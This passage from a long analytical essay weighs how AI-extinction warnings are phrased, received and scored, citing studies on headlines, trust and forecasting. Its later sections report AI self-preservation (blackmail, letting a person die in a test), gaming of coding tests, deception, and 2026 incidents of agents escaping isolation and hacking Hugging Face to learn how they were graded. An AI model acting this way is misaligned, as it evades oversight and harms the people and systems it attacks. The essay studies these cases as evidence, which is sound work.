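The middle part of the book is a story in which a fictional company, Galvanic, builds an AI called Sable that takes over the world. The AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for a cure. Here the authors simplify by adding detail, which makes the story much less probable than the general claim that some takeover would succeed, since every invented event could have gone differently. Piper reports that the authors take pains to say they are not predicting this particular sequence.

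The story can fairly help a reader understand how a much smarter opponent might win. Raemon points out that at several steps the story lists things the AI could try, some of which people might block, and then has the AI try the rest all at once. Potochnik's account would permit inventing details to show that pattern, and even leaving out some real causes. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a virus of the kind in the story is likely.

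The speed of events is harder to excuse. In the story, the company suddenly gives Sable much more computing power, and the AI starts to plot. Shlegeris finds this somewhat implausible because engineers would probably scale up in stages for practical reasons, though he thinks a company as careless as he expects would probably fare badly anyway. A commenter on his review doubts that stages would help. If the trouble began at 40,000 chips, a company that went from 20,000 to 200,000 would skip the stage where the AI misbehaved but could not yet hide it. Shlegeris suspects real companies would take smaller steps, and the commenter asks how anyone could be confident that even doubling was small enough.

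This repeats the dispute over step 3 on a smaller scale. Shlegeris is counting on years of experience with weaker systems. A story in which the dangerous AI appears all at once leaves out those years, so it can't be evidence about how much they would help. Piper already accepted that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. She thought the weakest part of the authors' argument was the idea that a laboratory might stumble into one overnight.

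## Do readers recover the qualifications that a headline leaves out?

The thesis sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states two conditions that the title omits. To recover them, readers must read past the title, notice the conditions and revise their first impression. Nobody appears to have tested experimentally whether readers do this with a warning about AI extinction. Researchers have tested the separate steps with news about crime, food, health and the weather, and some recent studies of AI warnings offer indirect evidence.

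### Reading past the headline

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that users had not clicked on about 75% of the links they shared. Some of those users may have read the article elsewhere, and people who buy a book are presumably more patient. But someone who comes across the book through a shared link will often see only its title.

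Reading the whole article doesn't fully undo a slanted headline either. In *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave students articles whose headlines emphasised either the main point or a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in a year but fallen by 10% over a decade, so a headline about the rise was true but misleading. Misleading headlines made readers remember the details of factual articles like this one less well, and affected the conclusions they drew from opinion pieces. The researchers think that a headline influences how people interpret the article, and that people then struggle to revise their first impression.

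Readers do notice hedges in the headline itself. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people took "increases" as a stronger claim than "can increase", and "can increase" as stronger than "might increase" or "is linked to". People did not consistently distinguish "might increase" from "is linked to", although the two mean different things to a scientist. By analogy, the public would probably notice the difference between "everyone dies" and "everyone could die", but might miss finer differences.

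### What journalists keep

Most people hear about technical work from journalists, who often work from a press release. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), a Cardiff University team led by Petroc Sumner and Christopher Chambers compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and the resulting news. A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When that happened, 81% of the news stories exaggerated too, compared with 18% when the press release was accurate.

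*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to 534 press releases from scientific journals. Exaggerated press releases were again associated with exaggerated news, but they attracted no extra coverage. When a press release contained a caveat, the odds of finding one in the news were nearly ten times higher. These are correlations, and cautious press offices may also deal with more careful reporters.

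Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 press releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned which changes to suggest for each. One suggestion was to make the headline and main claims match the evidence, for example by changing "increases cancer risk" to "may increase cancer risk" if the study had only observed a correlation. Another was to add an explicit caveat about cause and effect. Some press releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant change of wording. The team then examined 2,257 news stories.

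The researchers found small effects when they compared the groups as randomised. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with the wording suggestions and 52% without them. Caveats appeared in 15% of stories with the suggestions and 10% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Press offices had already begun to write more cautiously on their own and rejected many of the suggestions, so the groups ended up with similar press releases.

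The researchers also sorted the press releases by what they actually contained. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release's headline did, and 32% of the time when it didn't. An explicit caveat appeared in 20% of stories when the press release had one and in under 1% when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, so other differences between the press releases could explain part of the gap. The wording of the press releases still plausibly caused much of it, because journalists do copy from them. Neither comparison showed that caution reduced coverage.

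Even on the more favourable figures, four in five news stories omitted an explicit caveat that the journalist had received. Journalists kept careful wording more often when it was in the headline. If they treat a book in the same way, most will repeat its title and omit its conditions. However, a reporter covering a disputed forecast is more likely to call a critic than one writing about a study of wine and cancer.

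Press offices can change their habits, however. Bratton, Adams and colleagues found fewer overstated causal claims in press releases after the first Cardiff results came out (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 2020).

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Soares objects to carefully couched warnings partly because he thinks listeners distrust them. As some evidence that bluntness works, he reports in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that advisers in Washington were surprised by how strongly prominent people had endorsed the book. This is evidence that prominent people will endorse a blunt message, but it doesn't show that listeners trust blunt speakers more.

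The best evidence on trust comes from experiments on statistics in the news. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all. Participants read short news texts that gave a figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but a range barely reduced their trust in the figure or its source. Verbal hedges reduced trust somewhat more. The pattern held for contested subjects such as climate change and immigration, whatever people already believed about them.

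A larger experiment had a similar result. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that giving a range might slightly lower trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. Individuals differ, though. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews several older studies of environmental risk, in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of the opposite.

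This gives Soares some support on vague language, but it also suggests that speakers can state doubt in numbers without losing much trust. It applies less clearly to AI risk, because a range around an unemployment figure leaves a reader with nearly the same figure, whereas Carlsmith's low and high estimates for AI catastrophe were about 1% and 40%. A reader could reasonably conclude from so wide a range that nobody knows, and no study has measured how much that would reduce trust.

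### When a confident speaker is wrong

Confidence is persuasive until listeners learn that the speaker was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. Confident witnesses were more credible at first. When people learned that a witness had made an error, the witness lost more credibility if they had been confident about that point, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible. People seemed to judge whether witnesses knew the limits of their knowledge, which is a rough test of calibration.

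In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun found that participants gave confident advisers with poor records low credibility ratings when they could see those records. When the records were unavailable or cost money, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less willing to pay to see a confident adviser's record.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain the penalty by treating confidence as a commitment. A confident speaker stakes some reputation on the message, and listeners accept it partly for that reason. In their experiments, when a message turned out to be false, speakers who had been believed because of their confidence lost more reputation than speakers who had been believed for other reasons. The penalty also depends on how confidence is expressed.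 Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is overconfidence a social liability?*, found that people turned against overconfident advisers who had stated their confidence in words, but still preferred overconfident advisers to cautious ones if the confidence had shown only in their manner.

Yudkowsky and Soares put their confidence in writing, so they could not easily deny it later. But listeners cannot yet check their main claim, because nobody has built superintelligence. Going by Sah, Moore and MacCoun's results, Yudkowsky and Soares should benefit from their confidence for now. They would be penalized if somebody built superintelligence with current methods and people survived, or earlier if the public came to judge them on smaller predictions. In all the experiments, participants learned about the errors within one session, so the results give little idea of how a reputation fares when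 listeners must wait ten years to check a claim.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a medical trial that comes closer to a public warning. British adults read a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, worded in either certain or uncertain terms, and then received information that conflicted with it. Opinions of the vaccine fell further among those who had read the certain version.

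### False alarms and later warnings

A warning can also fail because earlier ones were false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimated that otherwise similar American tornadoes caused 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries in areas where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect is smaller for hurricanes. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that an unnecessary evacuation order had little influence on whether people on the coast of the Carolinas left when another hurricane approached shortly afterward.

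*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that helps separate the effects of false alarms from those of overconfidence. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast made participants more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. If this carried over to AI, a speaker who gave a probability would keep listeners longer than one who said only that disaster was coming.

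It is doubtful how well this carries over to warnings of extinction. Weather forecasters warn about the same kind of event many times, and everyone learns within days whether it came, whereas extinction can happen only once. The book gives no date, so its claim can't become a false alarm when a particular year passes. Coxon reports that colleagues fear extinction before the decade is over, and many people may treat that as a false alarm in 2030 even though he wrote "could". A successful warning might also look false, because if governments banned superintelligence and nobody died, the public would not see what the ban had prevented.

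### Tests of AI warnings

Several teams have tested warnings about AI on the public, but they have mostly varied the subject or the evidence, not the confidence of the wording. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but people were still more worried about immediate harms than existential risk. All the existential headlines went to the same group, so the experiments can't show whether more hedged headlines would have raised the ratings as much.

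Longer texts can change opinions too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards the readers saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing, but the results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. The excerpts contained some hedging, such as a sentence in which rapid progress "suggests" that AI "may soon" rival nuclear weapons.

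In their main experiment, with 718 other readers, Hou and colleagues compared texts that described AI in human terms with versions without those terms, and found hardly any difference in readers' opinions. They suggest that readers may respond more to substance than to style. Their result does not show that hedges make little difference, because "probably" and "using current techniques" are part of a claim's substance.

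*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages about AI from sets of four, drawn from a pool of 18 on six themes. Existential risk came last overall, and jobs and children came first. The paper also suggests that people may dismiss a message as stark as the book's title after it catches their attention, because reminders of death make people defensive. It infers this from general psychology and did not test the title. The method forces some theme to come last, so people could find extinction worrying and still choose jobs as a better reason to sign a petition.

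Evidence may persuade people more than a speaker's confidence does. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script moment by moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Engagious gives no effect sizes, and the second script differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction.

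An informal set of polls by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, comes closest to testing how qualifications affect readers. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the pollsters asked people how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one argument for the danger and asked again. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. In the main round of 500 people, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. The pollsters think the counterarguments explain the reversal, though they did not assign people to the two rounds at random. A counterargument also raises more doubt than a qualification such as a condition or a "probably".

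A live audience responded differently. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk on the book, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a physicist, for about 35. Attendees estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates rose most, by 12 percentage points, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them. There was no control group, the speaker was one of the researchers, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The results show that discussing objections doesn't always cancel the effect of a warning, but they can't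 separate the effect of Soares's confidence from that of his arguments.

### The claim that reaches the public

Qualifications may now be lost when AI systems, as well as journalists, restate a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one AI system to another many times. Hedged text became more assertive, and readers found the result more credible than the original. They also rated its level of confidence as more appropriate, at 4.41 on a seven-point scale against 3.72 for the original. If this holds for AI risk, a person who reads a technical paper through a chain of AI summaries could receive something closer to a popular claim, and trust it more.

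However, people don't simply adopt the popular claim at full strength. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would cause human extinction, but only 17% called it almost certain. Even after an hour with Soares, the Harvard audience was on average well short of certain. These figures measure what people believe, but nobody seems to have asked readers of the title what they think Yudkowsky and Soares are claiming.

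Readers can supply a missing "probably" because everyone has practice discounting confident predictions, but they can't supply a condition about training methods that they have never heard of. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside AI labs increasingly hear extinction odds as a safety alarm. The public therefore probably receives a weaker version of the short claim, that AI may well kill everyone, and seldom receives the conditional claim.

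## How can a slogan, a scenario and a hedged argument each be checked against evidence?

The claim that most of the public seems to receive, that AI may well kill everyone, gives a judge nothing to score. To grade a forecast, the judge needs an event that both sides would recognise, a date by which it should have happened, and a probability. The arithmetic after that is simple. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. In the version people now use for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

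(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Suppose two people forecast the same event, one at 0.98 and the other at 0.2.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The two forecasts are roughly the figures that Neel Nanda contrasted in his reply to Raemon.

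People also get a worse expected score if they state a number they don't believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04), but 0.77 by saying 98% to get attention. Someone who believes 98% can expect 0.02 by saying so, but 0.63 by saying 20% to sound sensible. These are averages, and a single result proves little, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

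### Claims that escape the score

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, so the record can only contain cases in which people survived. Gary Marcus's headline that AI is not going to kill all humans will therefore look right to anyone able to check it. When people survive, a forecast of 0.98 gets a Brier score of 0.9604, while a forecast of 0 gets a perfect score. Ranking forecasters by outcome therefore always puts flat denial first, however large the danger was.

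Adding a date and a number to a forecast helps less than one might expect. Evan Hubinger's forecast of over 10% within a decade, quoted in the L.A. Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), has both. If people are still here in September 2036, a forecast of 10% will score 0.01 and a rival's forecast of 1% will score 0.0001. But survival would be only weak evidence for the rival's view. It has a probability of 0.99 under the 1% forecast and 0.90 under the 10% forecast, so the likelihood ratio (how much more probable an observation is under one theory than under its rival) is only 1.1 to 1 in the rival's favour.

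Another problem is that the book's thesis is conditional. Until somebody builds superintelligence, the thesis leads one to expect survival, and if nobody ever builds it, the thesis can't be scored either way. If somebody did build it and people lived, a judge would still have to decide whether the builders had used "anything remotely like current techniques". The book's supporters and critics already disagree about how much those words cover. They could settle part of this in advance by naming the changes in method that would count, as Raemon began to do.

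Hedged texts are no easier to score when the hedge has no number. In *The Problem*, MIRI's staff write that they would be "moderately surprised" if, as of August 2025, AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Suppose no such AI exists in 2045. If the phrase meant 70% confidence that it would arrive by then, the Brier score would be 0.49; if it meant 95%, the score would be 0.90. MIRI's staff also write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out such AI within a year or two, which fits any probability above zero.

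A forecast with a date can still be too vague to score. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. If no such disaster has happened by May 2027, nobody will be able to say whether he was wrong. Buck Shlegeris's forecast from the same month is easier to score. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as putting "maybe 20%" on misalignment preventing people from going about life normally within a year. He counts death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as war or the release of bioweapons, so people could well be alive to score the forecast even if it comes true.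 In November 2027, his Brier score will be 0.04 if it hasn't happened and 0.64 if it has. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried the threat in dry qualifiers, and credits protesters' posters, which say that AI will kill us all, with at least being clear. But a judge needs those qualifiers to score a forecast, and the posters are useless for that purpose.

The predicted event also has to be clear. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence post, revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction seemed plainly to have failed, but the author checked and found the case more ambiguous. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025, but admits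 to not knowing how to define that. The worry behind the proposal is reasonable, since people can go on saying for decades that disaster is just around the corner. But AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so 2028 is unlikely to feel like June 2025 to anyone, and people will probably learn little from the test.

### The dispute over falsifiability

If the outcome can't be scored, the evidence has to come from the theory's other predictions. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that observations could show it to be false. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't meet this standard. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they note at the start that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.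 They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with evidence behind it, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only how future superintelligence will behave and nothing about earlier systems.

Critics of the claim that AI will kill everyone think there is plenty of evidence to test it on. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that friendly talk is weak evidence, because developers trained the chatbot until it talked that way. This reply is sound, because if a friendly system and an unfriendly one are equally likely to say "I'm here to help", the likelihood ratio is 1 and the remark is not evidence for either.

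Barnett and colleagues respond that the same reasoning would make us suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since we can imagine many motives for sharing food, including murder. The comparison depends on our long experience of coworkers who share food and do not poison it. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could get away with doing harm. But Barnett and colleagues are right that this reply creates a problem for the theory. If people can learn nothing about a system's goals from its good behaviour, they need some other evidence, or the theory can't be tested on present systems at all.

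A more general defence is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Yudkowsky's example in TIME is a chess game between a top program and a ten-year-old, in which nobody can predict the program's moves but everyone knows who will win. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) objects that the physical world is not a chessboard, because moving enough material around the globe to build a civilisation of machines would take a long time and such extensive preparations would be hard to hide. People can also predict the chess result only because they have watched computers win an enormous number of games. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky compares the inevitability of the outcome to the laws of physics, but physicists trust those laws because they have checked them in a great many other cases. A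 forecaster still needs some way to show that this particular endpoint is easy to predict.

The underlying disagreement is about whether anyone can learn from weaker systems. The book's argument that nobody would get a second try relies on a gap between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which can't take over the world either, and expect AI to pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice problems and fix them. A commenter on their essay defends the book by arguing that some dangerous behaviours would not appear until systems were very capable, and that a logical argument for expecting them still counts. That is true, but a judge then has to assess this part of the theory as an argument, because there are no results yet.

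Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, answers the charge of untestability by arguing that two theories are equally untestable if they make the same predictions about present systems. Someone who infers from today's polite chatbots that superintelligence will be safe is, he says, extrapolating just as far as someone who predicts danger. His reply shows that pessimists are not alone in having a testing problem, but it applies only where the two sides' predictions are the same. Barnett and colleagues make a prediction of their own. They say developers made language models much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and patching them, and they expect this to continue. Models that became steadily harder to control would be evidence against their view.

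They also give a reason for expecting it, in reply to the book's evolution analogy. They say evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what ends up in a brain, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Another commenter objects that developers have this fine control only in principle, because in practice they choose a simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating the network, and a description of both would fit easily into DNA. The rival theory is therefore also open to argument, but it includes a claim about present systems, that people mostly get what they train for.

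### Six kinds of misbehaviour

The closest thing to an empirical case in the book's supplement is a list of six kinds of AI misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say the list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and they contrast that theory with one on which it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues say every item fits a "human drives" theory better, and note that Hitler was a real person. A defender of either theory could explain the whole list.

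| Behaviour | If AIs have alien drives | If AIs have human drives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailing, scheming, writing worms and leaving itself messages | Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, however strange | People who fear for their position also scheme, and the training text is full of them |
| Several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented | Human life carries no weight of its own in the system's goals | Some people kill to survive, and in fiction AIs often do |
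| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks | It learned to want passed tests, not working code | People cheat when a test is easy to game |
| Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" | A thin layer of good behaviour gave way to something nobody had chosen | It copied antisemites whose writing it had read |
| ChatGPT flattering users extremely after an update | It learned to want approval, which only resembles helpfulness | Flatterers are common |
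| Chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | It pursues some kind of response from users even as they come to harm | People also encourage each other's delusions |

Both sides can claim the same list because they are mostly answering different questions, as some invented numbers help to show. Take the third item, and suppose a model of this kind would cheat regularly with probability 0.6 if it had alien drives, 0.1 if niceness were easy to train, and 0.8 if it had human drives. The likelihood ratio for alien drives over easy niceness is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6, so the cheating strongly supports Yudkowsky and Soares against the rival hypothesis they chose. The ratio for alien drives over human drives is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, so the same cheating slightly favours Barnett and colleagues over Yudkowsky and Soares.

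The alignment researcher Alex Turner points out that if some evidence can raise confidence in a theory, other evidence must be able to lower it. Suppose the probability that a model cheats is 0.6 under the theory of alien drives and 0.1 under the theory of easy niceness, so the probability that it is honest is 0.4 under the first and 0.9 under the second. Someone who starts out undecided between the two should become 86% confident in alien drives if the model cheats, but only 31% confident if it doesn't. A person who would dismiss an honest result, on the grounds that clever AIs behave well until it suits them not to, believes that both theories predict honesty about equally well. That person can't also treat cheating as six times more likely under alien drives. It is fair to hold anyone who cites the list to this standard, and the easiest way to meet it would be to say beforehand what the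 next model should do.

The ratios for the six items also shouldn't be multiplied together. Six independent ratios of 6 would give more than 46,000 to 1, but these items may not be independent, because flattery and encouraging a user's delusions may share a cause, and so may the blackmail and the killing. The cases were also picked from an enormous number of conversations, most of them uneventful. Barnett and colleagues stress how rare such behaviour is.

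The cheating is the hardest item to explain as imitation, because programs that had never read human writing have done the same thing. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a 1998 paper cited by one commenter on the Mechanize essay, describes a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because the researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The commenter argues that MIRI deserves no credit for foreseeing such failures, since the field had known about them for years. Cheating of this kind is evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour without any human example to copy, but researchers who reject the book's conclusion expected it too.

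Even if the human reading is right, it may not be very comforting. A third commenter on the essay would expect a high risk of disaster from a single superintelligent human with quite ordinary, probably selfish preferences.

### The authors' review after one year

On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares published a review with Duncan Sabien called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies to celebrate still being alive. Because the book's thesis is conditional, their survival is not evidence for or against it, and the evidence has to come from the events of the year.

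In the authors' account, Anthropic had found by March that its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. In May, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began to break loose inside OpenAI, and they soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies. That month, agents in a similar incident at Anthropic deceived people to achieve their goals. OpenAI disclosed its incident only at the end of July, and they say the situation turned out in August to be much worse than the first announcements had implied.

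Other writers confirm the outline. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, adds that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and that the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face, one of the victims, told it. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* says that there were hundreds of agents and that they attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The review borrows a more dramatic description of secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell over the summer, anointed leaders and investigated their own mortality. A judge should score what the agents did, not that description.

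The agents' actions support several steps of the book's argument. They pursued something their makers had not intended, sought internet access and resources as a means to it, and got a long way before anyone stopped them. Cybersecurity specialists mostly see a failure to take basic precautions, and AI as Normal Technology agrees that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Although poor security explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they tried to.

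The final step, from an AI that escapes to an AI that kills everyone, remains untested. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, finds that the attack followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, but without two main escalations. The agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. A supporter of the book can say that greater capability would add these escalations, while a critic can say that they are all that is in dispute.

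The incidents also fit one part of the theory rather badly. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are practically impossible to predict from its training. In Christiano's account, today's training produces models that want high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. That motive is dangerous but very predictable, because high scores are what the training rewarded. It fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that people get what they train for, and they had named this kind of cheating as one of the more plausible future risks. The incidents give less support to their confidence in observing problems and patching them. As they would have expected, OpenAI got the chance to learn from a failure that killed nobody, but the company was supposed to be observing and instead learned about the failure from the victim.

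### AI 2027: the title and the forecast

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI agents take over AI research, quickly become superintelligent and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. The scenario includes dates and often numbers, so people can check it in a way they can't check the book.

The title *AI 2027* is itself a slogan, and it names an earlier year than most of the authors expected. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". One of the authors later commented that the scenario was faster than their median but close to most of their modes, around 2027 or 2028. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives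 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 40% to later years. The mode is 2027, the median is 2029, and a title naming 2027 has a 75% chance of being wrong.

A scenario comes true only if every step does, so the chances multiply, as they do for Carlsmith's premises. Ten steps at 70% each leave about a 3% chance that the whole scenario comes true. Scenarios also tend to predict events too early, because a step can easily take years longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. A detailed scenario is therefore almost certain to be false as a whole, even if the probability given to each step is perfectly calibrated, so a fair judge has to score the steps individually.

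*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the scenario's predictions with actual results six months after the scenario was published. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. At the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 62% and 82%. The grader took August as the deadline and concluded that the predictions were late "by weeks, not months".

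Readers who accepted these figures still disagreed about the grade. One pointed out that August was only four months after publication, so a month's delay meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than forecast. Another calculated that the software score had risen by two points a month when the forecast needed three, which is a third slower. Readers also argued about OSWorld, because its developers had replaced the original test with a corrected version on which some models did better and others worse. The grader accepted the 25% and applied it to the rest of the story. By that measure the miss was small, since it moves the most dramatic events from January 2027 to about June 2027.

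More seriously, the early predictions may not have been a good test of the scenario. One reader suspected that even a hardcore sceptic would not have expected a much larger error for 2025. Another reader, who was somewhat sceptical, expected to disagree with the scenario only from the start of 2027. If believers and sceptics give an observation nearly the same probability, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The early hits show that the authors understood the trends of the time, but they are weak evidence about an intelligence explosion.

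Later checks relied more on resemblance between the story and real events. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed its own, slower estimates to the project, compared passages of the story with the news in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). One match is impressive, because *AI 2027* said that training an AI to write code would also make it a good hacker, and a year later Anthropic found that Mythos could discover thousands of serious software flaws as a by-product of general improvement. Other matches are looser. In the story, a company's "AI safety sympathizers" lose their influence or their jobs, and FutureSearch compares this with the US defence secretary's decision to label the whole of Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anyone who looks for parallels after the event will find some. FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to grade for accuracy, and it counts China's small part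 in the year's events as a miss.

The AI Futures Project also graded its own predictions for 2025. Its forecast of "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work, did badly. This surprised one reader, who had felt more progress than expected that year. The same reader noted that there was little good data on uplift, which makes a bad grade almost as uncertain as a good one.

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder had slipped to late 2029, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland to early 2032. A superhuman coder is an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineers but much faster and more cheaply. Newspapers reported the change as a delay to the end of the world. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on one in The Guardian, quotes Kokotajlo's reply that his team's estimates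 had been later than 2027 from the start and were now a little later still. In April 2026 both men moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, because the length of task that AI could complete had begun to double every four months instead of every five and a half, and because new coding agents had impressed them.

By November the group expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027, and Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming that year "after all". The most influential new evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, whose staff had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check this evidence, though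 they can check the forecast itself very well.

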